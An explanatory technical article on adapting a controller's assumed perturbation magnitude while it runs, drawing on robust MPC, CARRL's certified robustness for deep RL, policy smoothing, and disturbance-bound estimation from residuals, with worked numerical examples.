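# Adjusting a controller's robustness while it runs, when the size of the perturbation is unknown or changes

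## The robustness parameter and the two ways to set it wrongly

A controller, such as one that flies a drone or heats a building, repeatedly measures a system and chooses an action using a rule called a policy. The system's state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a delivery robot, these might be its own position and speed and those of the pedestrians around it. Both the measurements and the model the controller uses to predict the effects of its actions may be wrong. Robust control handles these errors by planning for the worst case. The engineer assumes a maximum size for the error, and the controller takes the action whose worst outcome, over all errors up to that size, is the least bad.

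A perturbation is any deviation that the controller did not choose, whether it comes from noise, wind or a deliberate attack. Its actual size is the true magnitude, and the size that the controller guards against is the assumed magnitude, or robustness parameter. Engineers usually set the assumed magnitude before deployment, using a data sheet or tests. The true magnitude may be unknown then, or may change later as a sensor ages or the weather shifts. Online adaptation means resetting the assumed magnitude while the controller runs, based on what has happened so far.

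### Where a perturbation enters

A sensor perturbation corrupts what the controller measures. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it with a ball: the measurement y may lie anywhere within a distance ε of the true state x. In the simplest version every component i satisfies

|y(i) − x(i)| ≤ ε(i),

which makes the "ball" a box; other definitions of distance give it other shapes. Each component has its own ε(i), because metres and joint torques share no scale, and a component that the sensor reports exactly gets a zero. Distance works the same in both directions, so if the measurement lies within ε of the true state, the true state lies within ε of the measurement. This matters in practice. The controller cannot draw a ball around a state it does not have, but it can draw one around the number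 it has just read.

A disturbance, by contrast, acts on the way the system moves. The standard linear model is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B describes how the input u changes it, and w is whatever else pushes the system during that step. The engineer assumes that w(t) always lies in some set W. Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, ask little more of w than this. Successive disturbances may depend on each other, part of w may be the mismatch between model and reality, and W may be wider than the range that really occurs. The boundary between disturbance and model error can also move. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, let a learned model predict the unmodelled forces on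 a quadcopter and treat the part that it fails to predict as the disturbance. Since the model goes on learning in flight, the true magnitude can change even in a steady wind.

The ball around the measurement and the set W are both uncertainty sets. An uncertainty set is the collection of possibilities over which the controller takes the worst case.

### The worst-case action

Let Q(x, u) be the total future reward that the controller can expect if the state is x and it takes action u now. With a measurement y and an assumed radius ε, the worst-case choice of action is

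u* = arg max over u of [ min over x in B(y, ε) of Q(x, u) ],

where B(y, ε) is the ball of radius ε around y. The inner minimum finds, for each action, the state in the ball in which that action would turn out worst. The outer maximum then picks the action with the best of these worst values. With ε = 0 the ball shrinks to the measurement itself and the formula returns the nominal policy, which treats its measurements as exact.

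Suppose a robot can go straight, swerve around a pedestrian, or turn round and leave. If the pedestrian is where the sensor places him, going straight is worth 0.9 and swerving 0.6. If he is half a metre closer to the robot's path, going straight ends in a collision, worth −0.25, while swerving is still worth 0.5. The nominal policy assumes the sensor is correct, so the robot goes straight. With an uncertainty radius of half a metre, the worst values are −0.25 for going straight and 0.5 for swerving, so the robot swerves. If the radius is three metres, it includes positions where swerving also ends in a collision, and turning round may then have the best worst-case value.

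Controllers often handle the worst-case disturbance by using only inputs that keep the next state within its limits for every w in W. Much of the work on this approach uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first, and plans again from the resulting state. If the plan must be the best one against the worst disturbance in W, planning becomes a min-max problem. *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026) states the problem in this form.

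The robustness parameter has several names in the literature. In Everett and colleagues' method, it is a radius in measurement space. Cherenson and Panagou's controller receives it at each step as a single number, an upper bound on the size of the disturbance over the coming horizon. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) places it in the margin terms of a control barrier function, a function of the state whose value measures how far the system is from danger.

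Elsewhere the uncertainty set is a ball of probability distributions. The engineer has a nominal estimate of how likely each next state is, and the controller guards against every distribution within a certain distance of that estimate. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) allows several definitions of distance, including f-divergences, a family of measures of how far two distributions differ.

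The parameter can also be a feedback gain. Suppose a system's state changes at the rate u + d, where u is the control input and d is an unknown disturbance of magnitude at most D, and the controller always pushes the state towards zero with strength k. If k exceeds D, the distance from zero shrinks at a rate of at least k − D. If k is smaller than D, the disturbance can drive the state away from zero. The gain k is therefore the assumed magnitude of the disturbance, although the controller contains no explicit set of possible disturbances.

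Some perturbations, such as Gaussian sensor noise, have no maximum size, so full robustness would require an infinite radius. Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of twice the standard deviation instead, which covers about 95% of the errors. The radius then depends on how much confidence the engineer wants as well as what they believe about the sensor, so two engineers with the same data sheet could reasonably choose different values.

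### Too small and too large

A water tank can show both errors. Let x be the level relative to a target, in metres, with limits at −1 and +1. At each step, a pump changes the level by u, which is at most 0.5 in either direction, and an unpredictable inflow or outflow changes it by w, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). A fuller tank is worth more money, so the controller aims as high as its margin allows. If it assumes that w is never larger than 0.2, it aims for 0.8, and the level stays at or below the upper limit as long as the assumption holds.

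Now suppose the true magnitude is 0.7. The level can then reach 1.5, well over the limit. From there the pump can lower the planned level only to 1.0, but the assumed margin requires 0.8 or less, so the controller also has no admissible action at the next step. The guarantee no longer holds when the assumed magnitude is too small, because the proof covered only disturbances inside W.

An engineer who fears this outcome might assume 0.5 when the truth is 0.1. The tank is safe, but the controller aims for 0.5 when 0.9 would have been safe, and loses the difference in storage at every step. Assuming 0.8 makes the problem unsolvable. The planned level has to stay within 0.2 of the target, but a disturbance of 0.8 could then take it to 1.0, and the pump can bring it back only to 0.5. No policy can keep this tank within its limits against every disturbance of up to 0.8, because the pump is weaker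 than the disturbance. A controller required to do so will run out of admissible plans in its calculations, however calm the real inflow is.

In this last case, the controller loses recursive feasibility, the property that if it can satisfy its constraints now, it can also satisfy them at every later step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the textbook argument for this property, which is that the unused remainder of the last plan, followed by one known safe input, is a valid plan for the next step. The argument holds for an exact model and fixed constraints, but disturbances or changing constraints need further analysis.

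Published methods are subject to the same two errors. Everett and colleagues prove their guarantees assuming that the controller's radius equals the true one. Their bound on how far the chosen action falls short of the best one requires only that the ball contain the true state, so a larger radius would keep the bound valid but loosen it. With a smaller radius, the ball may exclude the true state, and the bound is no longer guaranteed. Shi and Jones note that robust MPC can be so conservative that it harms performance and shrinks the region from which the controller has an admissible plan. Engineers therefore often soften the constraints, letting the controller break them at a penalty.

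Schott and colleagues show that too much robustness can make an agent overly cautious. In their small grid world, the agent has to walk past dangerous cells to reach a goal. With a rather large uncertainty set, the standard robust planning method avoids the path to the goal altogether. Everett and colleagues' simulated robot also fails to reach its goal when the radius of its uncertainty set is very large.

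Both errors can go unnoticed, for different reasons. A margin that is too small does no harm until a large perturbation arrives, so it may look like good tuning for months. An overly large margin slightly degrades performance at every step, but causes no accident that would prompt anyone to check it. If the perturbation's true magnitude drifts, any fixed setting may be too small at some times and too large at others. Everett and colleagues mention in passing that their radius could be adapted online when the perturbation's size is unknown or the sensor noise varies, but they keep it fixed in each of their experiments.

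### Adapting in training and adapting in operation

Adversarial training is a related line of research that also adjusts the size of a perturbation, and its similar vocabulary can cause confusion. In adversarial training, a learning agent practises against an adversary that perturbs its measurements, actions or surroundings. The designer has to make the adversary strong enough for the agent to learn from it, but not so strong that the task becomes impossible and the agent has no success to learn from.

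Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, tested this on three simulated locomotion tasks, with the adversary's weight in the executed action set at 0.2 or 0.01. The stronger adversary clearly lowered performance in the training environment on some of the tasks. But when they changed physical parameters such as the robot's mass, most of the agents trained with the stronger adversary were more robust. Their method therefore varies the weight, ε, during training. The agent executes the mixture (1 − ε)a + εb, where a is its own action and b is the adversary's, and the method raises or lowers ε according to how the distance between a and b compares with its recent average.

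Schott and colleagues go further by letting the attack's strength depend on the situation. Their adversary may do damage only as long as the agent can still achieve a chosen fraction of the gap between the worst-case return and the undisturbed return. This keeps the attack weak when the agent has to cross a narrow bridge, but allows a much stronger attack in open ground, where the agent can recover.

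All this adaptation ends when training ends. The resulting policy tolerates a range of perturbations, but nobody adjusts ε while the policy is in use. During training the designer creates the perturbation and so knows its size, whereas a controller in operation has to infer the size from its effects. Mistakes are also less serious in training, at least in a simulator, where a badly chosen strength wastes a run. In operation the same mistake can make a robot hit a pedestrian. A policy trained to be robust may still need an assumed perturbation size at run time, and the two kinds of adaptation can be combined, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

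### What a running controller can learn from

The most direct evidence is the residual, the difference between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured. If the controller measures the whole state exactly and the matrices A and B are right, the residual x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t) is the disturbance, one sample per step. The disturbance can rarely be measured this directly. Cherenson and Panagou's quadcopter measures its state but not the rate at which the state changes, so they cannot calculate the disturbance at an instant and instead compare predicted and measured motion over a period of time. With a sensor perturbation, the true state is never available for comparison, so the residual mixes the error in the last measurement, the error in the new one and any disturbance in between.

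A miss, meaning a step on which the outcome falls outside the set the controller predicted, is a coarser signal. It reduces each residual to a yes or no, which is all that the conformal methods use in their basic update. A constraint violation is coarser still. Shi and Jones enlarge the disturbance set after a violation and shrink it otherwise. This signal measures what the engineer cares about, but it shows that the margin was too small only after the system has left the permitted region. That may be acceptable in a building that is half a degree too cold, but hardly in a car.

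Reward is the least specific of the signals. It reflects the controller's whole behaviour, including performance lost to excessive caution, which misses and violations do not measure. But a poor reward does not show whether the margin was too small, too large or unrelated to the problem, and the average may take many steps to become informative.

### Three kinds of promise

The strongest kind of guarantee holds at every time step. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025), for example, proves that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, the system satisfies its constraints at all later times for every disturbance in the assumed set. The theorem does not cover disturbances outside that set, and online adaptation exists because the engineer cannot be sure the assumed set is right.

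Many adaptive methods promise a long-run average instead. Let v(t) be 1 if the state violates its constraints at step t and 0 otherwise. Shi and Jones's weaker version requires that the average

(v(1) + … + v(t)) / t

be at most a chosen rate α in the limit, as t grows without end. Their example is a European building standard that permits 5% of the time outside the comfort range. Over a year that comes to about 18 days, and an average does not prevent them from falling in a row, in the coldest weeks. The stronger version requires the average to stay at or below α at every t. With α = 0.05 this rules out any violation before step 20, though later ones can still cluster once the controller has built up a good record. Cherenson and Panagou's promise is also a limit, on the share of horizons over which their bound really contains the disturbance, and it carries over to safety only if the controller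 remains recursively feasible.

A chance constraint, which limits the probability of violation at each step, falls between these and the every-step guarantee. It generally requires some knowledge of the distribution of disturbances. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) describes another drawback: constraints that hold only with a set probability do not by themselves ensure that the next planning problem has a solution, so the designer has to add constraints to ensure that it does.

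Regret measures reward rather than safety. Over T steps it is

R(T) = (total reward of the best fixed policy in a stated class) − (total reward received),

with the best policy chosen in hindsight. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step against that policy tends to zero. This suits a controller that picks among a few prepared policies without being told which perturbation it faces. The yardstick is a single policy, however, and under drift the best single policy may be mediocre throughout: too timid in the calm and too bold in the storm. A collision enters the sum as one bad reward, and enough good ones afterwards will offset it.

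## What a wrong setting costs a learned policy

The harm from assuming the wrong perturbation magnitude is easiest to measure on a controller that takes the magnitude as a number at run time, because an experimenter can change that number alone. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced such a controller, CARRL, and Everett and colleagues added guarantees and experiments a year later. The work is several years old and its networks were mostly small, but its experiments vary the true and assumed magnitudes separately in three tasks.

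CARRL starts from a deep Q-network, a neural network already trained to estimate Q(x, u) for a short list of possible actions. It keeps the network's weights and changes only how the action is chosen, picking the one with the highest worst-case value instead of the highest nominal value. Earlier tools for checking neural networks, many of them built for image classifiers, could detect that a small change in the input might alter the decision. Detection alone is of limited use to a robot, which must act at every step, even when its decision is fragile.

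### From a box of states to a lower bound

The worst-case rule requires the lowest value of Q(x, u) over all states x in the ball around the measurement. Finding this minimum is NP-complete for the usual kind of network, so no known exact method stays fast as the network grows. CARRL therefore uses an existing method, Fast-Lin, to compute a lower bound on the minimum.

Each neuron in the network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and passes z through a ReLU, a function that returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The measurement and the radius ε give every input a lowest and a highest value. From these, CARRL works out the lowest value l and the highest value h that z can take in each neuron, layer by layer. If l and h are both positive, the neuron passes z on unchanged. If both are negative, it outputs 0. If l is negative and h positive, the neuron is undecided, and CARRL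 encloses its output between two parallel lines:

h/(h − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h/(h − l) · (z − l).

With l = −1 and h = 3, for instance, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). At z = −1 the lower line gives −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Allowing this gap keeps the calculation fast.

Every neuron now behaves like a straight line, so the whole network has a linear function beneath it. For each action u there is a vector of slopes g(u) and a constant c(u) such that Q(x, u) is at least g(u)·x + c(u) for every x in the ball. The lowest value of a linear function over a ball has a formula. Write the true state as y + ε⊙v, where y is the measurement, ⊙ multiplies component by component, and v is any vector of length at most 1. Only the term (ε⊙g(u))·v depends on v, and its minimum is minus the dual norm of ε⊙g(u). The lower bound is therefore

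Q_low(y, u) = g(u)·y + c(u) − ‖ε⊙g(u)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where p is the norm that defines the ball. For a box, p is infinite and q is 1, so the last term is the sum of ε(i)|g(i)| over the components. Each measurement costs the action its own uncertainty times the action's sensitivity to it. CARRL calculates Q_low for every action and takes the action with the highest result.

The slopes and the constant depend on ε, because a wider box leaves more neurons undecided and pushes their two lines further apart. Everett and colleagues sampled one large ball exhaustively and found that the lowest value for an action was 0.3, while the bound was 0.16. To check whether this looseness changes behaviour, they also computed tighter bounds with a linear programme. For radii below 0.1, the two versions chose the same action on more than 99% of steps. CARRL did slightly better than the tighter version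 when ε was too small and slightly worse when it was too large. The looser bounds make the controller a little more cautious than its setting suggests.

### The choice between two actions, and its certificate

Suppose the state is a single number and the network is exactly linear. At the measured state, action 1 has a value of 10 and action 2 has a value of 8. For each unit by which the true state differs from the measurement, action 1's value changes by 30 and action 2's by 5. If the difference can be as large as ε, their worst-case values are 10 − 30ε and 8 − 5ε, which are equal at ε = 0.08. The controller takes action 1 when ε is below 0.08 and action 2 when it is above.

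| Assumed ε | Worst case, action 1 | Worst case, action 2 | Choice | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | action 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.75 | action 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.10 | 7.0 | 7.5 | action 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 7.0 | action 2 | 9.0 |

The last column is the sub-optimality certificate, an upper limit on how much value the controller loses by not knowing the true state. Everett and colleagues compute an upper bound Q_high in the same way as the lower one, and prove that

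Q(x, best action at x) − Q(x, chosen action) ≤ [max over u of Q_high(y, u)] − Q_low(y, chosen action).

In the proof, the best action at the true state x is worth at most the highest upper bound, and the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives the result. Both bounds require x to lie in the ball, which is certain only if the assumed magnitude is at least the true one.

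In the example, a controller that assumes ε = 0.05 takes action 1 and certifies a loss of at most 3.0. If the true state is 0.3 below the measurement, and the values of both actions fall in that direction, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 6.5, so the loss is 5.5. The controller's calculation gives no sign that the certificate is false. With an error of 0.1 the loss would have been only 0.5, so the certificate can hold by luck even when the assumed ε is too small. Raising ε makes the certificate valid again but soon makes it useless. At ε = 0.2 it allows a loss of 9, which is more than action 2 is worth at the measured state.

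The certificate is also based on the network's estimate of the reward, which may differ from the actual reward. The paper assumes that training has produced the correct values, but acknowledges that real training does not quite do so. If every estimate is within δ of the correct value, the certificate grows by 2δ. The chosen action stays the same because every lower bound drops by δ.

### Cartpole, pedestrians and Pong

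In the cartpole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns one point per time step up to a cap of 200. Everett and colleagues trained a small network, the nominal policy, on exact measurements, then perturbed its measurements of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Their attack uses the network's gradient to push the measurements to the edge of the permitted range, in the direction that should make the nominal policy take the worst action. Averaged over 200 random starts, an attack of size 0.075 cut the nominal policy's reward from 200 to 105. CARRL scored 200 under the same attack with an assumed magnitude of 0.1. Much larger assumed magnitudes lowered its reward steeply, whatever the size of the attack.

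This recovery may slightly overstate how robust the method is, because the attack targets the nominal policy. An attacker who knew about CARRL's rule might choose different perturbations.

The collision-avoidance task simulates a robot and one other agent moving in two dimensions. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 if it runs out of time. The attack alters only the measured position of the other agent. In the main tests, that agent walks straight to its own goal without giving way. Each result is an average over 5 random seeds, with 100 trials per seed.

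Assuming a larger perturbation reduced collisions under both attacks and noise. Reward rose with the assumed size up to about 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. Lütjens and colleagues had put the drop at about 0.1 in their earlier version of the experiment. Collision counts alone would not show the drop in reward, because a robot can avoid collisions by keeping away from everyone.

The drop has two causes. First, the network's estimates may be badly wrong in situations that were rare in its training. A robot that runs away enters such situations, and a large ball contains them even when the robot is somewhere familiar, so the minimum over the ball can fall on one of these errors. Second, even with perfect estimates, a large enough ball contains a collision for every available action, which leaves the robot no good reason to proceed. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.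 One of the attacks had a size of 0.23 metres, so a controller set to exactly that size would already have been in the range where reward drops.

The Pong experiment tests the same idea on images. Before each decision, the adversary finds the ball on the screen and moves it down by up to 7 pixels, which makes the nominal policy place its paddle too low. CARRL tries every upward shift from 0 to ε pixels, runs the network on each of the ε + 1 corrected images, and takes the exact minimum rather than a loose bound. In 50 games for various combinations of true and assumed shift, reward peaked where the two were roughly equal and fell when the assumed shift was larger. However, the designers gave the controller not only ε but also the direction of the shift, which was always down.

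### Why the true magnitude is not always the best setting

Under attack, the setting with the highest reward was close to the true magnitude in cartpole and Pong, and rose with it in collision avoidance. When Everett and colleagues instead added uniform random noise to the cartpole measurements, the best setting was smaller than the noise bound. In collision avoidance, the best setting was only weakly related to the size of the noise, and Lütjens and colleagues had found no relation. In their example of a successful run, the assumed magnitude was 0.1 metres, while the noise could reach 0.4 metres.

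An attacker picks a point on the edge of the box, in a harmful direction. Uniform noise can land anywhere inside the box, and with several measurements it almost never lands near the worst corner. If the four cartpole errors are independent, the chance that all four fall in the outermost tenth on the harmful side is 0.05 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 160,000. This helps explain why noise of up to 0.5 reduced the nominal cartpole score to 145, while an attack less than a sixth as large reduced it to 105.

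The worst-case rule assumes the worst perturbation within its radius at every step, so it can earn less on average than a rule that assumes a smaller radius. Suppose the robot that can go straight or swerve has a sensor with uniform noise of up to 1 metre towards or away from the robot's path. Going straight is worth 0.9, unless the pedestrian is at least half a metre closer to the path than he appears, when it causes a collision worth −0.25. That happens a quarter of the time, so going straight earns 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.61 on average. Suppose that swerving earns 0.55. A controller that knows the noise bound and assumes a radius of 1 metre will swerve. A controller that assumes a radius of less than half a metre will go straight and earn more on average.

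It will also hit a pedestrian one time in four, because the reward penalizes collisions too lightly. With a penalty of −10 per collision, swerving would easily earn more reward. But a rule that tunes the radius based on reward will still depend on the collision penalty the designer chose. The radius that maximizes reward can be far from the one that keeps people safe, and it need not equal the noise bound.

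The certificate also fails to hold if the assumed magnitude is below the noise bound. In the 2019 cartpole experiment, noise of up to 0.25 lowered the reward from 199 to 141, and an assumed magnitude of 0.05 raised it to 180. If the four errors are independent, each lies within 0.05 on a fifth of the steps, and all four do on about one step in 625. The defence recovered most of the lost reward even though its uncertainty set almost never contained the true state. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the assumed magnitude is large enough for the certificate to hold.

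The best robustness setting can also be larger than the true perturbation. In a further collision-avoidance test, Everett and colleagues left the sensor measurements exact and made the other agent steer towards the robot some or all of the time. The best setting was above zero against every such agent, and tended to be larger against those that steered towards the robot more often. The extra distance the robot kept compensated for behaviour that was absent from the network's training. A controller that matched its setting to an accurate estimate of the sensor error would have removed this protection.

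### Changing the radius at every step

CARRL can change its radius ε without retraining, because ε enters only the calculation of the bounds. It is also fast enough to do so between actions. On a single desktop processor, a cartpole decision took 0.68 milliseconds on average with the bounds and 0.24 with the network alone. In collision avoidance, the figures were 1.85 and 0.30 milliseconds. At the cartpole speed, a controller could try ten radii in about 7 milliseconds.

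Robustness that a policy learns in training can't be adjusted as freely. Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a policy for a simulated running robot against attacks on its measurements, using three random seeds per setting. Training at one constant attack size made the policy robust to attacks near that size, but not to much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the size at random during training made it robust to a wider range of attacks, though with lower returns than their own adaptive method.

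A policy that plays perfectly under one size of perturbation can fail almost completely under a larger one. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) includes scores for Pong players under attacks that change pixel brightness, where 21 is a perfect win and −21 a total defeat. One player, trained for robustness with SA-DQN, scored 21 when the attack could change each pixel by 1 part in 255, but −19.4 at 3 parts in 255. A version trained with a different way of bounding the network still scored 21 at 3 parts in 255, but fell to −19.6 at 5.

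Neither CARRL paper adapts the radius online, and the later one explicitly leaves open how to tune it efficiently and keep the guarantees when the attack size is unknown. Computing time is not an obstacle, but a rule that lowers the radius after a period with little perturbation can invalidate the certificate without any visible sign.

### Later certificates

Subsequent work has widened what a certificate covers. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that CARRL guarantees only the network's estimated value at each step. They certify the expected total reward of an episode instead. Their controller adds Gaussian noise to each measurement before the policy receives it, which blurs the effect of any small deliberate change. The guarantee holds for every attacker whose perturbations δ(1), δ(2), … satisfy

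√(‖δ(1)‖² + ‖δ(2)‖² + …) ≤ B,

where B is a budget for the whole episode. The attacker may spend it evenly or save it for the moments that matter, such as when the Pong ball is close to the paddle. Some individual actions may change under attack without breaking the guarantee. In Pong and cartpole, the certified minimum for the defended policy was higher than the average reward that undefended policies earned under a practical attack.

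This budget suits a short burst of interference better than a sensor that is always slightly wrong. An error of 0.075 on each of four measurements has length 0.15 at every step, so over 200 steps it requires a budget of 0.15 × √200, or about 2.1. Over 20,000 steps the same error requires a budget ten times as large, and no fixed budget B is large enough for a controller that runs indefinitely.

The most recent extension deals with risk. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the expected total reward R with

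(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0.

For small β this is roughly the mean of R plus β/2 times its variance, so an unpredictable policy scores lower than a steady one with the same average. The paper bounds this quantity from below by replacing the set of possible attacks with a larger set of probability distributions over whole episodes. Finding the worst case in the larger set is a convex problem with two unknowns, which the paper solves using simulated episodes and a 99% confidence margin.

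The larger set grows quickly with the budget. For attacks measured by the sum of absolute changes, its radius is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where ε is the budget, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.05, the noise level in the Lunar Lander experiment, a budget of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, at which the set would exclude nothing. The derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first measurement of the episode. Kumar and colleagues prove that using the entire budget at the first step is the worst case in their setting, but Li and colleagues assume it for a different objective and other ways of measuring the attack.

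Experiments show that a designer can also make a policy too cautious in training. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the certified bound improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. A machine-maintenance problem suggests why. Repairing a worn machine costs 2, and waiting until it breaks down costs 5. A cautious policy repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to delay a needed repair. An extremely cautious policy repairs machines that are nearly new, and the extra repairs cost more than the protection saves.

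Neither of these certificates includes a rule for changing the budget during operation. *Policy smoothing* and its risk-sensitive successor can give a bound for each of several budgets, but someone still has to decide which budget currently describes the sensor. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) instead prepares several policies in advance.

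## Estimating the size of the perturbation from measurements

The most direct way to choose the assumed magnitude is to measure the perturbation as it happens. With exact measurements and a correct model, each residual r(t) = x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t) is a true sample of the disturbance. The controller still has to compute a bound on the next disturbance from n such samples.

### The largest residual so far

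The simplest rule takes the largest residual so far, the running maximum, as the assumed magnitude. This requires no knowledge of the distribution, only that the samples be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, which are not independent. Among n + 1 exchangeable samples, the largest is equally likely to be in any position, so the last one exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1). After 99 steps, for example, the next disturbance has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the running maximum.

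That 1% applies to a single step. Suppose an engineer records 99 residuals, freezes the bound, and lets the controller run for another 100 steps. If no two disturbances are equal, the largest of all 199 falls among the last 100 with probability 100/199. The chance of at least one miss is therefore about one half over those 100 steps, and it rises to 91% if the run lasts 1,000 steps. Updating the bound after every miss does not change these probabilities, because the first miss comes at the same step either way, but it does reduce the number of later misses. Over 1,000 steps, a frozen bound produces 10 misses on average, and an updated one produces about 2.4 (1/100 + 1/101 + … + 1/1099).

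The 1% is also an average over different sets of 99 samples. If the disturbances are independent, the chance that a frozen bound has a true miss rate above q is (1 − q)^99, which is about 5% for q = 3%. On average, about one in twenty machines set up this way will miss on more than 3% of its steps. Using the tenth largest of 999 residuals as the bound also gives an average miss rate of 1%, but the true rate varies much less from one set of samples to another.

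Engineers often multiply the measured maximum by an inflation factor to cover what the sample left out. How well this works depends on the distribution. If the size of the disturbance is uniform between 0 and D, the largest of 99 samples is almost always close to D, and a factor of 1.05 fails to cover D only 0.8% of the time. But if the wind is usually mild and once in a thousand steps a gust arrives that is three times as strong as anything else, a record of 99 steps has a 91% chance of containing no gust, and the factor would then have to be 3. Choosing the factor requires an assumption about the part of the distribution that the data do not cover, so it brings back some of the guesswork that the measurements were meant to replace.

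### Windows, forgetting and drift

Under drift the samples are no longer exchangeable. The running maximum also never falls, so a single storm leaves the controller cautious for good. A sliding window avoids this by taking the largest of only the last L residuals. Forgetting lets the bound b decay between large residuals:

b(t+1) = max( |r(t)|, λb(t) ), with λ between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.99, the bound halves after 69 quiet steps. Even when nothing drifts, both rules miss more often than the full running maximum does. A window of 99 residuals keeps missing about one step in a hundred, while the miss rate of the full running maximum falls as 1/n.

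When the size of the disturbance drifts, the window of measurements used to estimate it must be short enough to be current but long enough to include values near the limit. Suppose the size is uniform between 0 and D, D falls by δ at every step, and the estimate of D is the largest residual in the last L steps. The window still contains residuals from when D was larger, so the estimate can be too high by up to δL. A short window has few samples near the limit, so the estimate is typically too low by about D/L. The two errors are equal when L = √(D/δ). With D = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the window is 100 steps and the errors are about 0.01. If the drift is a hundred times faster, the window shrinks to 10 steps and the errors grow to about 0.1.

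When D is rising, lengthening the window does no harm, because old residuals can only raise the maximum, but it does not help either. Only recent samples can land near the new limit, and the limit keeps rising while they accumulate, so the typical shortfall is about √(Dδ) however long the window is. Memory therefore protects performance only when the perturbation shrinks, and the dangerous case is when it grows. A large inflation factor can cover the shortfall if the engineer knows roughly how fast D can rise.

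The controller can also break exchangeability. If A and B are slightly wrong, the residual includes model error, which depends on the state and the input. A controller that lowers its margin after a quiet period moves the system into states it previously avoided, where the model may be worse and the residuals larger.

### Learning the model and the bound together

Set-membership estimation keeps every model that could have produced the data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, stack the state and input into one vector z(t) and the unknown matrices into one matrix θ. The method keeps each θ for which x(t+1) − θz(t) lies in the disturbance set W at every recorded step. As long as W contains every disturbance that occurred, the true θ is among those kept.

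If W is too small, the method can fail without warning. For example, suppose the true value of a is 1 in the system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t). On one step the state goes from 2 to 1.9, so the disturbance is −0.1. On a later step it goes from 1 to 1.2, so the disturbance is 0.2. If the disturbance is assumed to be at most b in magnitude, a must be within b/2 of 0.95 to fit the first step and within b of 1.2 to fit the second.

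| Assumed bound b | Values of a consistent with both steps | Includes the true a = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | no |
| 0.18 | 1.02 to 1.04 | no |
| 0.20 | 1.00 to 1.05 | yes, at the edge |
| 0.30 | 0.90 to 1.10 | yes |

An empty set proves that at least one assumption is wrong. At b = 0.18, however, the result is a narrow range that looks precise but excludes the true value of a. The smallest bound that leaves any possible value of a is 1/6, which is below the actual disturbance of 0.2. In general, the smallest bound consistent with the data is never above the largest disturbance in the record, and it is usually below it because the fitted model can account for part of the disturbance.

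Some applications fix the bound in advance instead of estimating it. In *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025), for example, the engineer must choose a bound at least as large as every disturbance in the data history. Others look for the smallest bound consistent with the measurements. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) models a person's mental state during partly automated driving and checks the model against occasional self-reports. It minimizes the sum of the disturbance and measurement-error bounds, while requiring that the states the model can reach include every state consistent with each report. The measurement-error bound must be at least half the spacing of the reporting scale, because answers are rounded to that scale. A large enough disturbance bound would satisfy the reachability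 requirement by itself, so the data do not fully determine how to divide the error between the two bounds.

Li, Yu and colleagues take the more cautious approach when the bound is unknown. Their algorithm, UCB-SME, learns a conservative upper bound on the disturbance from the data and uses it to build the set of models. If a tight bound is known, the width of the set shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps for common distributions such as the uniform, whereas the standard error bound for least squares shrinks as 1/√T. UCB-SME keeps the 1/T rate without knowing the bound, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of √n, where n is the number of state variables.

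The fast rate comes from disturbances close to their limit, since these rule out the most models. In the table's example with b = 0.20, the disturbance of exactly 0.2 puts the lower end of the range at the true value. The proof therefore assumes that each component of the disturbance regularly comes close to its upper and lower limits. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) finds the same dependence in nonlinear systems. A disturbance with rare gusts satisfies this assumption only weakly, so the set of models shrinks slowly. The running maximum also does badly in this case.

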